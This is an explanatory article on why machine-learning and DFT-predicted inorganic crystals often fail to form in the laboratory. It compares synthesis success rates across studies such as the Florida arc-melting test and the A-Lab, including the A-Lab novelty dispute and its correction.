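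The effect of the choice of functional depends on the chemistry. Aduru (2026), in *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts*, analysed the 139,541 GNoME crystals for which DeepMind released r²SCAN energies. About 13% of them are unstable with r²SCAN. Among four-element compounds without lanthanides, the share is 4% for alloys with no metal from the scandium-to-zinc row and 31% for oxides that contain such a metal. In many of these oxides, some electrons stay close to one metal atom, and PBE spreads them out too much. Databases correct for this with an extra energy term, the Hubbard U, for eight metals including iron, cobalt and manganese. Crystals containing one of the eight had about 3.5 times the odds of a changed verdict, and the excess persisted in compounds where the databases do not apply the correction. These figures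 measure disagreement between two approximations, and r²SCAN is not always closer to experiment.

### Competitors missing from the hull

Leaving out a competing compound can only make a material look too stable, whereas an error in a calculated energy can make it look more or less stable than it is. GNoME's count of stable crystals shrank once its crystals were compared with one another, and the same happens in smaller searches. An and colleagues re-examined 894 materials that an earlier machine-learning search had reported as stable. They removed duplicates, rare-earth compounds and entries already in the Materials Project, which left 603. When they rebuilt the hulls with a fuller set of competitors, only 298 were still stable. The least stable of the rest was 164 meV per atom above the hull.

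Vanadium bromides show how this happens. The Materials Project listed VBr₂ and VBr₃ as stable, and the newly proposed VBr₅ was on the hull when compared with only those two. The same search had also produced VBr₄ and a lower-energy structure for VBr₃. Adding both lowered the hull, leaving VBr₅ 29 meV per atom above it and the old VBr₃ structure 122 meV per atom above.

A database can also lack the target compound's lowest-energy structure. For Ti₂Pt₈Si, the lowest-energy structure in OQMD is 5 meV per atom below the hull, while the lowest in Alexandria is a different structure, 90 meV per atom above it. Both databases contain the same competing compounds, so at least one of these values must be wrong, as Di Gianluca and colleagues point out.

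### From absolute zero to the furnace

At a given temperature and pressure, the stable outcome is the one with the lowest Gibbs free energy,

G = H − TS,

where H is the enthalpy, which for a solid is close to the DFT energy, T is the temperature and S is the entropy, a measure of how many ways the atoms can move and arrange themselves. At absolute zero the second term vanishes. As the temperature rises, G falls fastest for the substances with the most entropy. Crystals with heavy atoms and soft bonds vibrate slowly and have more entropy than light, stiff ones. Gases have far more than solids.

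Bartel, Millican and colleagues (2018), in *Physical descriptor for the Gibbs energy of inorganic crystalline solids*, used measured data to test the common shortcut of counting temperature's effect on gases but not on solids. At 900 kelvin (627 °C), the shortcut put formation free energies off by about 50 meV per atom for compounds whose elements are both solid. The error was about 100 meV per atom if one element was liquid and about 200 if one was a gas, as in oxides, nitrides and halides. The error is smallest when both elements are solid because a compound's vibrational entropy is roughly the sum of its elements' entropies. For the same reason, the error should be smaller when a solid compound competes with other solid compounds, though it may still exceed the compound's margin of stability.

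Heating can change the relative stability of compounds that look almost equally stable in a database. The lanthanum niobium oxide LaNb₃O₉ and the lanthanum gallium oxide LaGaO₃ are 31 and 33 meV per atom above the hull at absolute zero. According to Schlesinger and colleagues, LaNb₃O₉ becomes more stable as the temperature rises and LaGaO₃ becomes less stable.

Some predicted crystals are unstable to even slight vibrations. A DFT relaxation stops when the forces on the atoms are close to zero, but this can also happen in an unstable arrangement, like a ball balanced on a ridge. An and colleagues used a learned interatomic potential to test their 298 remaining crystals for this problem and found that 111 had at least one vibration that would carry the atoms away from their predicted positions. They also simulated each crystal at elevated temperature for a nanosecond, and 46 lost their structure.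 The two tests disagreed on 107 crystals, partly because heat can stabilize a structure that is unstable at absolute zero.

### Disorder: the case of Hf₂MoIr

Half of the atoms in Hf₂MoIr are hafnium, a quarter are molybdenum and a quarter are iridium. In the predicted crystal each element has its own sites. In the simplest disordered version, hafnium keeps its sites while molybdenum and iridium share the other half at random. If every arrangement of the two metals is equally likely, which is called ideal mixing, the entropy per shared site is

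−k (½ ln ½ + ½ ln ½) = k ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 0.0862 meV per kelvin. The metals share only half of the sites, so the entropy per atom of the whole crystal is 0.5 k ln 2, or about 0.030 meV per kelvin. At 1000 °C, which is 1273 kelvin, mixing lowers the free energy by

1273 × 0.030 ≈ 38 meV per atom.

The ordered compound is 12 meV per atom below the hull in OQMD, 9 meV below it in the Materials Project and 4 meV above it in Alexandria.

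Whether molybdenum and iridium mix depends on the ordering energy, which is how much more energy the random arrangement has than the ordered one on the same sites. At 1000 °C, ideal mixing favours disorder if the ordering energy is below 38 meV per atom. The hull margins do not give this energy, because they compare the ordered crystal with a mixture of other compounds. Subtracting one of them from 38 would therefore not show which version is stable. The example shows only that the entropy of mixing and the hull margins are of similar size.

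The ordering energy also sets the temperature below which order should appear. If it were 20 meV per atom, the ideal-mixing formula would favour disorder above about 670 kelvin (400 °C). Below that, the ordered crystal would be more stable, but the atoms might move too slowly to form it.

Di Gianluca and colleagues made Hf₂MoIr, one of 34 predicted compounds, and held it at 1000 °C for a week. They found no sign of order between molybdenum and iridium. Hafnium was only partly on its own sites, so the real crystal had more mixing entropy than the estimate above. About 12% of the sample by weight had separated into another phase, probably Hf₂Ir. The ordered compound might be stable only at lower temperatures, might never be stable, or might need more than a week to form, and the experiment does not show which. Researchers are developing models that predict disorder from a compound's formula.

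### Oxygen pressure and evaporation

A reaction that absorbs or releases oxygen also depends on how much oxygen is in the furnace. Oxygen gas consists of O₂ molecules, so changing its pressure by a factor of ten changes the free energy of each oxygen atom by ½ kT ln 10, or about 126 meV at 1000 °C. At that temperature, switching from air, which is 21% oxygen, to argon with ten parts per million of oxygen lowers the free energy by about 0.55 eV per oxygen atom. Fe₂O₃, the iron oxide in many red pigments, loses some oxygen and becomes Fe₃O₄ if the oxygen pressure is low enough.

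The energy above the hull often does not depend on pressure, however. In the decomposition study by Bartel and colleagues, 63% of 56,791 compounds compete only with other compounds. For these, changing the pressure of an elemental gas shifts the compound and its competitors equally, so the energy difference between them stays the same. Another 34% compete with a mixture that includes a pure element. Changing that element's pressure can make such a compound more or less stable, so a chemist who uses the wrong gas may fail to make it.

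Evaporation changes a sample's composition. If a chemist weighs out equal numbers of A and B atoms to make AB, and a tenth of the A atoms evaporate, a tenth of the B atoms are left over and end up as pure B or in a compound rich in B, however stable AB is. The samples that Di Gianluca and colleagues melted usually lost under 2% of their mass, but one, a compound of scandium, palladium and gold, lost 16%. Their first attempt at an aluminium, iron and cobalt compound lost 9%, and they had to make it again. Reactive elements can also pick up atoms from their surroundings. A sample meant to become LaRuC₂ contained ruthenium metal and probably lanthanum hydroxide, which suggests it had oxidized.

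### Reactions that stall

Even if we knew the exact free energy of every compound, we could predict only where a reaction should end, not how long it would take or what would form on the way. *Autonomous decision making for solid-state synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023) describes how precursors typically react two at a time. Each pair forms an intermediate, and each step uses up some of the free energy that drives the mixture towards the target. If an early intermediate is very stable, little energy is left to drive the last step.

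The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₆₊ₓ, known as YBCO, is a well-documented case of a mixture that stalls. Chemists usually make it from yttrium oxide, copper oxide and barium carbonate. According to *Observing and modeling the sequential pairwise reactions that drive solid-state ceramic synthesis*, no reaction in this mixture has a substantial driving force until the temperature passes 900 °C. Below that, the barium stays in its carbonate, and the synthesis takes more than 12 hours. Replacing the carbonate with barium peroxide doesn't change the target or its energy, but it shortens the synthesis to about 30 minutes. This is partly because the peroxide has a larger driving force, and partly because it leads the mixture through different intermediates and a partial melt, in which atoms move much faster than in a solid.

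Schlesinger and colleagues calculated how strongly an intermediate can compete in the case of LaNb₃O₉. A published recipe heats La₂O₃ and Nb₂O₅ at 1000 °C, and the overall reaction is

La₂O₃ + 3 Nb₂O₅ → 2 LaNb₃O₉.

Where the two starting powders touch, they can also form LaNbO₄, which at the synthesis temperature releases 115 meV per atom more than forming LaNb₃O₉, the target. Any LaNb₃O₉ that forms can then react with leftover La₂O₃ to make LaNbO₄, releasing up to 186 meV per atom. For LaGaO₃, which is about as far above the hull, the corresponding figures are 57 and 55 meV per atom. The LaNb₃O₉ recipe comes from a collection of successful syntheses, so this obstacle can be overcome, but the energy above the hull is not enough to identify it.

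The wrong crystal can also form because it is easier to start. A new crystal begins as a tiny cluster, and for a round cluster the energy needed to reach a size at which it keeps growing is

16πγ³ / 3g²,

where γ is the energy cost of each unit of surface and g is the energy released per unit of volume. The surface cost is cubed, so if two polymorphs release the same energy, one whose surface costs 20% less has only about half the barrier. If the reaction releases a lot of energy, a small difference in stability between the polymorphs hardly changes g, and the one with the cheaper surface can form first even though it is less stable. If the reaction releases little, the same difference matters much more. *Selective formation of metastable polymorphs in solid-state synthesis* (2023) tested this idea on LiTiOPO₄, a lithium titanium phosphate, and found that the choice of precursors could decide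 which polymorph formed.

Kedar Hippalgaonkar gives another example, Cu₃SnSe₄, in *AI4X Roadmap* (2025). This compound of copper, tin and selenium is stable in theory, but a different phase formed because of the kinetics of the synthesis and the atoms' local structural preferences.

Sometimes heating a sample for longer is enough to turn most of it into the intended compound. When Di Gianluca and colleagues first melted and cooled their ZrPt₅Si sample, the compound made up only 29% of it by weight, and the rest was other phases. After a week at 1000 °C, the ZrPt₅Si was 97% pure.

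### Compounds that screening discards

Keeping only compounds on the hull would reject about half of the inorganic crystals that chemists have reported. Some of these rejections would come from errors in the calculated energies. Huang and colleagues found that PBE without the databases' corrections puts Fe₂O₃ 17 meV per atom above the hull and MnO 39 meV per atom above it. Both occur in nature, Fe₂O₃ as the common mineral hematite.

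Many of the others really are metastable. *The Thermodynamic Scale of Inorganic Crystalline Metastability* (Sun, Dacek and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 29,902 observed phases and proposed that metastable ones generally formed under conditions in which they were the most stable, then persisted when conditions changed. Diamond, for example, forms deep in the Earth, where high pressure makes it more stable than graphite. Rapid cooling can also preserve a structure that is stable only when hot.

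Metastable materials can be useful because their structures differ so much from those of stable materials. According to *Machine learning the metastable phase diagram of covalently bonded carbon*, carbon has many metastable forms at room temperature and pressure, ranging from metals to insulators. Metal–organic frameworks, whose pores can store or separate gases, appear to be metastable as a class. Dallmann, Saha and Rosen (2026), in *Predicting the Thermodynamic Limits of Metal–Organic Framework Metastability*, calculated hulls for more than 20,000 frameworks and related compounds and concluded that permanent pores always raise a framework's energy. The ferroelectric form of hafnium oxide that semiconductor researchers want is also above the hull.

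Researchers can loosen the filter, but this lets in many compounds that nobody can make. A cutoff of 67 meV per atom keeps about 95% of the reported compounds in the ICSD, but the share of MatterGen's crystals that pass also rises steeply as the cutoff is raised. Sun and colleagues argue that chemists may be unable to make some low-energy metastable compounds because those compounds were never the most stable phase under any conditions.

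A firmer upper limit on a crystal's energy is the energy of the amorphous solid with the same composition, which has no repeating pattern. A crystal above this limit is very unlikely to be made in a laboratory. *Thermodynamic limit for synthesis of metastable inorganic materials* (2018) tested the limit on more than 700 polymorphs in 41 common material systems, and it held for all those known to exist. The limit varies widely from one chemistry to another, so no single cutoff suits every search.

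## How often do predicted compounds form in the laboratory?

To measure how often predicted compounds form, researchers have to try to make every compound on a list of predictions and publish the failures along with the successes. Few groups have done this. Their success rates range from zero to 94%, partly because each group defined success differently.

In November 2026, Di Gianluca and colleagues at the University of Florida reported the broadest test so far under a strict definition of success. They tried to make 34 predicted three-element compounds and counted a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. Three of the 34 succeeded.

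### How the Florida group chose its targets

All 34 compounds were on or near the convex hull in OQMD, the Materials Project or Alexandria. The group drew them from three lists, each based on a rough idea of what might make a predicted compound more likely to form. A "system" in the table is a set of elements and all the compounds they form.

| Where the targets came from | Targets | Formed an ordered structure | On the hull and never reported |
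|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 meV per atom above the Materials Project or OQMD hull, in systems with no known three-element compound | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| On the OQMD hull, in systems with exactly one known three-element compound | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| On the Alexandria hull, with a low predicted chance of disorder | 8 | 5 | 0 |

The group hoped to find new compounds in systems with no known three-element compound, but none of those ten targets formed as predicted. The Alexandria list looks the most successful, but chemists had already made three of its five successful compounds, and a 1974 paper had listed the composition of a fourth, YCoSi₃. The group had relied mainly on the databases' labels to screen out known compounds, and those labels are incomplete. For example, the Materials Project labels YSnCu "theoretical", although the ICSD has an entry for it. A more thorough search turned up the older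 papers only later.

Every target also had to suit arc melting. The group chose this method partly because it avoids the repeated grinding and firing of solid-state synthesis and the trial and error of growing crystals from a molten solvent. They melted each sample three to five times under argon, for 15 to 30 seconds at a time, and turned it over between melts. They made 59 samples of the 34 compositions, remaking some to correct a weighing error or reduce evaporation. They then sealed eight samples in silica tubes and held them at 1000 °C for a week.

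### What formed

| Result | Targets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A predicted structure that is on the hull in at least one database | 6 | ZrPt₅Si |
| A different ordered structure, above the hull | 2 | YCoSi₃ |
| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 | Hf₂MoIr |
| Another solid solution | 1 | ScPd₂Au |
| A mixture of other phases | 11 | GdFeGe₃, which separated into three known compounds |
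| Not the predicted structure, and otherwise unidentified | 4 | La₂PdAu₂ |

The three new compounds are GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. Each made up more than 90% of its sample by weight after the week at 1000 °C. YSnCu and ScCrC₂ also formed as predicted but were already known. The sixth, YAl₃Cu₂, is a borderline case. Its aluminium and copper atoms are mostly where the calculation predicted, but a known compound has the same type of structure with the proportions of the two metals reversed. The group therefore left YAl₃Cu₂ out of the strict count.

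GdPt₂Ge also shows that the choice of database affects the result. The group picked it from OQMD, but the structure that formed has the lowest energy in Alexandria. A different structure has the lowest energy in OQMD, and the sample contained none of it. If each target were scored against the database that supplied it, the strict result would be two out of 34.

Looser definitions give much higher rates from the same samples:

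- Three of 34, or 9%, formed a predicted structure and were new.
- Six, or 18%, formed a predicted structure, new or not.
- Eight, or 24%, formed some ordered structure at the right composition.
- Eighteen, or 53%, did so if disordered versions count too.

The best-known result in the field uses a definition close to the last one. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* reports that a robotic laboratory in California succeeded with 36 of 57 targets (63%), counting partly disordered versions of the targets. Much of the difference between 9% and 63% therefore comes from the definition of success, though the materials also differ.

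The Florida counts are uncertain too. For three of the ten disordered compounds, X-ray diffraction could not distinguish the disordered version from the predicted one, so the count of six could be as high as nine. With only 34 targets, a count of three would be compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 24%, even if the targets were a random draw from the databases. They were not, so the real uncertainty is wider than that.

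### What a single method leaves open

Arc melting makes some predicted compounds harder to obtain because a small melted sample cools quickly, which can lock in disorder from high temperature. The week at 1000 °C did not produce the predicted order in either Sc₃Pd₂Cu or Hf₂MoIr.

According to the group's list of samples, none of the eight that were reheated came from the 15 targets that gave mixtures or unidentified phases. Some of the 15 might have improved with the extra week of heating, as ZrPt₅Si did. But all three new compounds were identifiable before the extra heating, while nearly all of the 15 showed no sign of the predicted structure. Small amounts could have escaped notice, because the group's search software did not reliably find phases that made up less than about 10% of a sample. The group could not rule out such a small amount of the predicted structure in La₅Al₃Co₂.

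The 9% success rate is therefore best read as a minimum for these 34 compounds, because another method might make some of those that failed to form. The rate also applies only to metallic compounds that survive melting. The test included no oxides, sulfides or phosphates.

### Which targets were worth trying

Di Gianluca and colleagues found in retrospect that three checks would have removed most of the failures. None of the checks requires a new DFT calculation.

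The first is the predicted chance of disorder, meaning the probability that two or more elements will share a site in the crystal. A published neural network estimates this from a chemical formula. It gave 14 of the targets a probability above 50%. None of the 14 formed an ordered structure, and nine formed a disordered version of the predicted one.

A target should also be below the OQMD hull, preferably far below it. All four targets more than 30 meV per atom below the hull formed an ordered compound at the right composition, although for two of them a different structure had the lowest energy in OQMD.

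Finally, the predicted structure should withstand small vibrations, which the group checked with a learned interatomic potential. For eight targets, every structure below the hull failed this check, and none of the eight formed. They include LaNiSi₃ and GdFeGe₃, which were well below the hull and had a low predicted chance of disorder. Passing the check does not guarantee that a structure will form, since both the predicted structure of YCoSi and the one that formed instead pass it.

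Eleven targets pass all three checks with a disorder probability under 20%. Eight of these formed an ordered structure, and none of the other 23 did. The group found the rules by examining these same 34 results, so the match is weaker evidence than a test on new targets would be. The eight also include three compounds that were already known and two that formed a structure other than the predicted one. By the strict standard, the rules raise the hit rate from three in 34 to three in 11.

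The disorder check may also do worse elsewhere, because it was trained on compounds that chemists have already made and may be partly recognizing familiar chemistry. The group says that the strongest tests would use compositions nobody has examined, and that the field needs many more targets than 34.

### Four earlier tests

The best result on record is more than a decade old and did not involve neural networks. In the 2015 paper *Prediction and accelerated laboratory discovery of previously unknown 18-electron ABX compounds*, Gautier, Zhang and colleagues studied compounds with one atom each of three elements and a total of 18 valence electrons, the outer electrons that take part in bonding. Chemists had made 83 of the 483 possible combinations. For each of the other 400, the group calculated the energies of many candidate structures, drawn from about 40 types, and compared the lowest with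 the energies of competing materials. They predicted that 54 would be stable.

They then tried to make 16 of the 54 by arc melting and by heating in sealed tubes. Fifteen formed in the predicted structure, and electron microscopy confirmed the structure and composition of each. The exception, AlNiP, was predicted to be only very weakly stable. Six of the 15 were pure, and the other nine were mixed with other phases.

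This group also tried to make compounds that the calculation had ruled out, which is rarely done. All nine attempts failed, including ScIrTe, although its close relative ScRhTe had formed. Without such controls, a high success rate could mean only that almost any compound in the family can be made.

Narayan, Bhutani and colleagues (2016), in *Computational and experimental investigation for new transition metal selenides and sulfides*, had the opposite result. They searched 27 systems for which the ICSD listed no three-element compound, each combining a metal such as strontium or lanthanum, a metal from the scandium-to-zinc row, and sulfur or selenium. They used a statistical model trained on known crystals to predict which ions could replace which, then calculated the energies with DFT. This produced 24 candidates. They set aside three that resembled known compounds whose layers do not quite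 fit together and six that were not expected to have interesting magnetism, and tried to make the other 15. None of the 15 formed, and the products were almost always simple two-element compounds, such as calcium sulfide and manganese sulfide.

The group had expected a low success rate. To avoid missing stable compounds, they kept candidates up to 100 meV per atom above the hull, and they estimated that only 5–10% of these would be stable. At those rates, 15 attempts would yield no successes about 20–50% of the time.

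*How the AI-assisted discovery and synthesis of a ternary oxide* (Montoya, Grimley and colleagues, 2024) reports the first of these tests to involve machine learning in a repeated search. A program at the Toyota Research Institute had explored 192 systems of two metals and oxygen, using a learned model to choose each batch of DFT calculations. Montoya put the screening cost at about $2.50 per compound identified, according to Dairaghi's *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*. The laboratory work was slower. Chemists picked six of the systems and two predicted compositions in each, then heated mixed powders while an X-ray instrument recorded what formed. None of the 12 predicted compounds appeared.

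One system, calcium–ruthenium–oxygen, did give two phases that the group could not match to any known phase. They isolated one of them by heating within a narrow range around 550 °C. It has about 1.6 calcium atoms for each ruthenium atom and a slightly expanded version of the structure of CaRuO₃, a known compound, but its magnetic behaviour is different. The group counts it as a new phase that the program helped them find by suggesting the right elements, which is a much weaker claim than that the program predicted the compound. A stricter judge might call it a calcium-rich form of CaRuO₃.

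Walters, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic accessibility and sodium ion conductivity*, started from a known sodium conductor, Na₄TiP₂O₉, and calculated which other metals could replace titanium. Robots at the California laboratory and chemists working by hand then tried metals that form ions with charges of 3+, 4+ and 5+. They obtained one new compound, Na₄SnP₂O₉, and only after a long search for a recipe, in which one planning program considered 34,880 possible reactions between pairs of starting materials. Walters and colleagues report that the tin compound's structure at room temperature resembles that of hot Na₄TiP₂O₉, with small differences that they have not resolved.

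| Test | Targets | Hull | Method | Definition of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues, 2015 | 18-electron metallic compounds and semiconductors | Their own | Arc melting and heating in sealed tubes, adjusted for each target | Predicted structure, unreported compound, mixtures allowed | 15 of 16 |
| Narayan and colleagues, 2016 | Sulfides and selenides | Their own | Sealed tubes, reactive gas, thin films | Predicted compound forms | 0 of 15 |
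| Montoya and colleagues, 2024 | Oxides | Their own | Powders heated in air, with follow-up on promising cases | Any new phase in the system | 1 of 6 systems, 0 of 12 predicted compounds |
| Walters and colleagues, 2025 | Sodium phosphates of one structural family | Their own | Solid-state synthesis by robots and by hand | New compound in the family | 1 compound |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues, 2026 | Metallic compounds from many systems | Public databases | Arc melting, one week of heating for eight samples | Predicted structure, unreported compound | 3 of 34 |

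### Why the rates differ so much

Chance can explain only the lower end of the spread in success rates. If the true rate were the Florida group's 9%, 15 straight failures like Narayan's would happen about a quarter of the time, but 15 successes in 16 attempts, like Gautier's, would almost never happen.

The hull is the most obvious possible explanation for the groups' different results. Four groups calculated their own, while the Florida group relied on public databases, which have to cover millions of entries with one standard procedure. But calculating their own hull was not enough, because those four groups made anywhere from none to almost all of their predicted compounds. How they calculated it may matter more. Gautier's group considered many structures for each formula and corrected for DFT's known errors in formation energy. Narayan's group mostly placed new elements in known structures,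 because a full search for the lowest-energy arrangement across 27 systems would have taken too much computing.

It also matters how far below the hull a target lies. All six of Gautier's pure compounds were at least 130 meV per atom below it, about five times the typical margin of the compounds that formed in Florida. Gautier's group had also passed over many predicted compounds with weak stability, so the 16 it chose were among the more likely of the 54 to form.

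However, a compound can be predicted to be stable by a large margin and still fail to form. Seven of the 15 compounds that failed to form in Narayan's study were at least 68 meV per atom below the calculated hull. LaFeSe₂ was 176 meV below it, further than the cutoff that separated most of Gautier's pure samples from the mixtures. All seven contain iron, whose electrons PBE often describes poorly. Narayan's group tried an energy correction, but it made too little difference to change the decision for most candidates. This suggests that a margin linked to success in one family of compounds is a poor guide to the odds of success in another.

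The choice of compound family probably has the largest effect on the success rate. The 18-electron compounds follow a simple electron-counting rule, and chemists had already made many related compounds. The 18-electron compounds also seem less prone to disorder. The neural network used in Florida gives a disorder probability below 20% for ten of Gautier's 15 compounds. Montoya's targets were much less promising, because many required silver or ruthenium to give up more electrons than these metals usually do in air.

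Effort per target is harder to compare, because groups rarely count it the same way. Gautier's chemists adjusted temperature and time for individual compounds. Montoya's group deliberately limited the work on any one prediction. Narayan and colleagues list a single mixture, heated to 600 °C, for LaFeSe₂, their most stable candidate. A few more recipes might have changed some of these results. Walters' group obtained its one compound only after working on the recipe at length.

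The groups also counted mixtures differently. In Florida, a target counted as formed only if it was the largest phase in the sample, whereas Gautier's group counted it in any mixture that contained it. Of the 15 compounds Gautier's group counted, the Florida rule would keep the six pure ones and two more of high purity, but it might reject some of the other seven. The group's rate would then be between 50% and 94%, still far above anyone else's.

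How strictly a study defines novelty can change its success rate just as much, as the Florida group found with its Alexandria list. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) reports success with 7 of 16 targets, but most of the seven were already known.

### Would chemists have done better on their own?

Even a hit rate of 9% could be an improvement on exploratory synthesis, which also fails often. Nobody knows how often, because chemists seldom publish attempts that gave nothing new. These unreported attempts are known as "dark reactions" (Gautier and colleagues).

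The figures people quote for comparison do not fill this gap. Basita Das, a materials scientist at MIT, told Dairaghi in 2024 that a chemist can produce one or two new materials in five years. That estimate doesn't include the number of attempts per material. Montoya and colleagues concluded from their own experience that AI had not yet made their work faster than a "normal" discovery effort, but they had no measured rate for a normal effort.

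For a fair comparison, experienced chemists and a prediction program would each choose targets from the same set of elements, using the same databases of known compounds. The researchers would fix the list of targets and check each one against the older literature before any synthesis began. One laboratory would then try to make all the targets, with the same number of attempts for each, and the people analysing the diffraction patterns would not know whether a chemist or the program had chosen each one. The researchers would publish every result.

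The two sides would also have to agree on their goal. A program usually predicts an exact composition and structure, while chemists exploring a system often start with neither and welcome any new phase they find. By the chemists' standard, Montoya's calcium ruthenate is a success, and the four unidentified Florida samples might contain other successes. All of these are failures if the goal is to make the predicted compound.

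The result could also depend on which systems were chosen. Seven of Gautier's 15 compounds fill gaps in two blocks of the periodic table where most of the neighbouring combinations were already known. The calculation predicted stable compounds for 16 of the 17 gaps in those blocks, so a chemist who guessed that every gap could be filled would have agreed with it in all but one case. The calculation was more useful for a compound such as ScRhTe, which belongs to a group of combinations in which no compound had been reported.

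No published study appears to have made such a comparison. A study that did would have to be larger than any of the tests above, because each side would need about 60 targets to distinguish a true hit rate of 10% from one of 30% with reasonable confidence.

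## When is a sample a new material?

In November 2023, a group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Chemists argued that the group's software had misread many of the samples and that none of the compounds was new. The group later changed the count to 36 of 57 and replaced "novel materials" with "inorganic materials" in the paper's title, which was originally *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. Chemists have raised related objections to GNoME's list and to the one compound that MatterGen's developers made.

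### How the A-Lab chose recipes

The targets came from compounds on the hull or less than 10 meV per atom above it that the Materials Project labels "theoretical", meaning the ICSD has no matching entry. According to *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, the group removed compounds containing radioactive, toxic or very rare elements, and any composition it found in a handbook or in a collection of recipes from about 24,000 papers. Of the 432 that remained, 146 were predicted not to react with air, and the group kept those whose precursors were easy to obtain.

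Software then proposed up to five recipes per target. The paper's supplement gives the phosphate MgNi(PO₃)₄ as an example. The first recipe used the most common precursor for each element, which gave magnesium oxide, nickel oxide and an ammonium phosphate. For the second, a model trained on 33,343 published procedures chose a similar material, BaMg₂(PO₄)₂, which chemists had made from barium carbonate, magnesium oxide and a different ammonium phosphate. The software replaced the barium carbonate with nickel oxide. Another model estimated a temperature for each recipe, and the group used the rounded average, 900 °C, for all five so that the samples could share a furnace.

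Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and measured its X-ray diffraction (XRD) pattern in eight minutes. If the target made up less than half of the sample, another program planned more experiments. It had the same precursors heated to a lower temperature to find which intermediates formed, then looked for precursors that would avoid the unhelpful intermediates.

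This worked for CaFe₂P₂O₉. The precursors in the first recipes reacted to form calcium phosphate and iron phosphate, which release only 8 meV per atom when they combine into the target. A different pair of iron and phosphate precursors formed another intermediate, CaFe₃P₃O₁₃, which releases 77 meV per atom when it reacts with calcium oxide. At 1000 °C, that recipe produced a sample that was 75% target.

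The A-Lab tested 353 recipes, and 30% produced their target. Of the 36 compounds now counted as successes, 30 came from the recipes modelled on the literature and six needed the follow-up program.

### How software read the diffraction patterns

For each target, the group trained a neural network to recognize the target and the known ICSD compounds that share its elements. The group calculated the target's reference pattern from its predicted structure. PBE makes unit cells about 4% too large on average, which moves the peaks, so other networks corrected the cell size first. The group then trained the network on 200 simulated patterns per compound, with strain, impurity peaks and other flaws.

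A second program carried out the Rietveld refinement. It had learned by trial and error which parameter to adjust next, with a reward based on how much it reduced the mismatch between the calculated and measured patterns. It trained on eight patterns, all from samples of one compound, Li₂MnO₃. When the program's fit was poor, chemists took over. If they suspected disorder, they fitted a disordered version of the target, and they still counted the sample as a success if the structure and overall composition were otherwise the same.

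### Why 17 targets failed

The group blames slow reactions for 11 of the 17 failures. In each, at least one step released less than 50 meV per atom. Chemists later reground and reheated five of these samples by hand and remade the other six at higher temperatures. Two targets formed, Mg₃NiO₄ and Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂, bringing the total to 38 of 57.

Two more failures had other experimental causes. Phosphate evaporated from the mixture for CaCr₂P₂O₉, leaving 0.37 phosphorus atoms per metal atom instead of the intended 0.66. Mo(PO₃)₅ melted and cooled to a glass.

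The group suspects that calculation errors explain three of the failures. Every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃, a well-known compound that DFT places 120 meV per atom above the hull. If DFT gave LaMnO₃ the correct energy, the hull would be lower and La₅Mn₅O₁₆ would probably be above it. The group found a similar error behind YbMoO₄ and suspects one behind BaGdCrFeO₆. The last failure, Ta₄PbO₁₁, was metastable from the start, and more stable compounds formed instead.

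These explanations are plausible, and the group tested the one about slow reactions by regrinding and reheating. It held for two of the 11 targets, but the other nine still did not form. The group saw no clear link between a target's distance from the hull and whether it formed. The Florida group did see one, among metallic compounds with a wider range of margins.

### The critics' analysis

Leeman and colleagues, at Princeton and University College London, reviewed all 43 products the Berkeley group had reported, including the two made by hand. The Berkeley group had counted 36 as full successes, because the target made up more than half of the sample, and seven as partial successes. Leeman's group checked whether known compounds could explain each diffraction pattern, and found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36.

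| Problem | Compounds affected, of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit is too poor to identify the compound | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit is not the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows the predicted order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

Sometimes the diffraction pattern is evidence against the predicted order. If nickel and antimony had separate sites in Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂, the pattern would have a very strong peak at 17.9°. The measured pattern instead matches the disordered version, which chemists reported in 2003.

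In other cases, the diffraction pattern can't show whether the compound is ordered. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the peak that would reveal order is at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°. Five of the products are oxides of lead, antimony and a third metal, related to the pigment Naples yellow. Chemists reported disordered versions of all five in the 1980s. In the tin compound, order would hardly change the pattern. Leeman and colleagues assign such samples to the known compound, which is normal practice in chemistry but doesn't prove that the ordered compound is absent.

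Some samples may not have been mostly the target in any form. Leeman and colleagues explain the Ba₂ZrSnO₆ pattern as a mixture of 44% BaSnO₃ by weight, 21% of a known disordered compound with the target's composition, and two leftover starting powders. The 21% would be well below the A-Lab's own 50% threshold.

Leeman and colleagues accept that the A-Lab made three compounds: MnAgO₂, Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂ and CaFe₂P₂O₉. All three were missing from the 2021 copy of the ICSD that DeepMind had used, but other researchers had reported them by the time the A-Lab paper came out. By this count the success rate is 3 of 58, or 5%, and none of the three is a new material.

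The critics' analysis is also limited, because they reconstructed the patterns from published plots, which lowers the quality of the data. They say their fits could be improved, and they refined only some of the 43 patterns in detail. For the rest, they matched peaks to known compounds, which is enough to cast doubt on an identification but not to establish a different one.

### The reply and the correction

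In its first response, quoted by Leeman and colleagues, the Berkeley group said that the A-Lab offers "a rapid way to prove that a substance can be made", after which human chemists take over. The group also said that the compounds were new to the A-Lab.

In *Author Correction*, published in *Nature* in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues write that their claims of novelty were "subject to misinterpretation" and that they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which they had included in the training data by mistake, from their 41 reported successes. They also reanalysed the other 40 by hand, and reviewers checked the work. The reanalysis supports 36 and is inconclusive for the other four. The one-sentence summary in PubMed Central's copy of the corrected paper still credits the A-Lab with 41 novel compounds.

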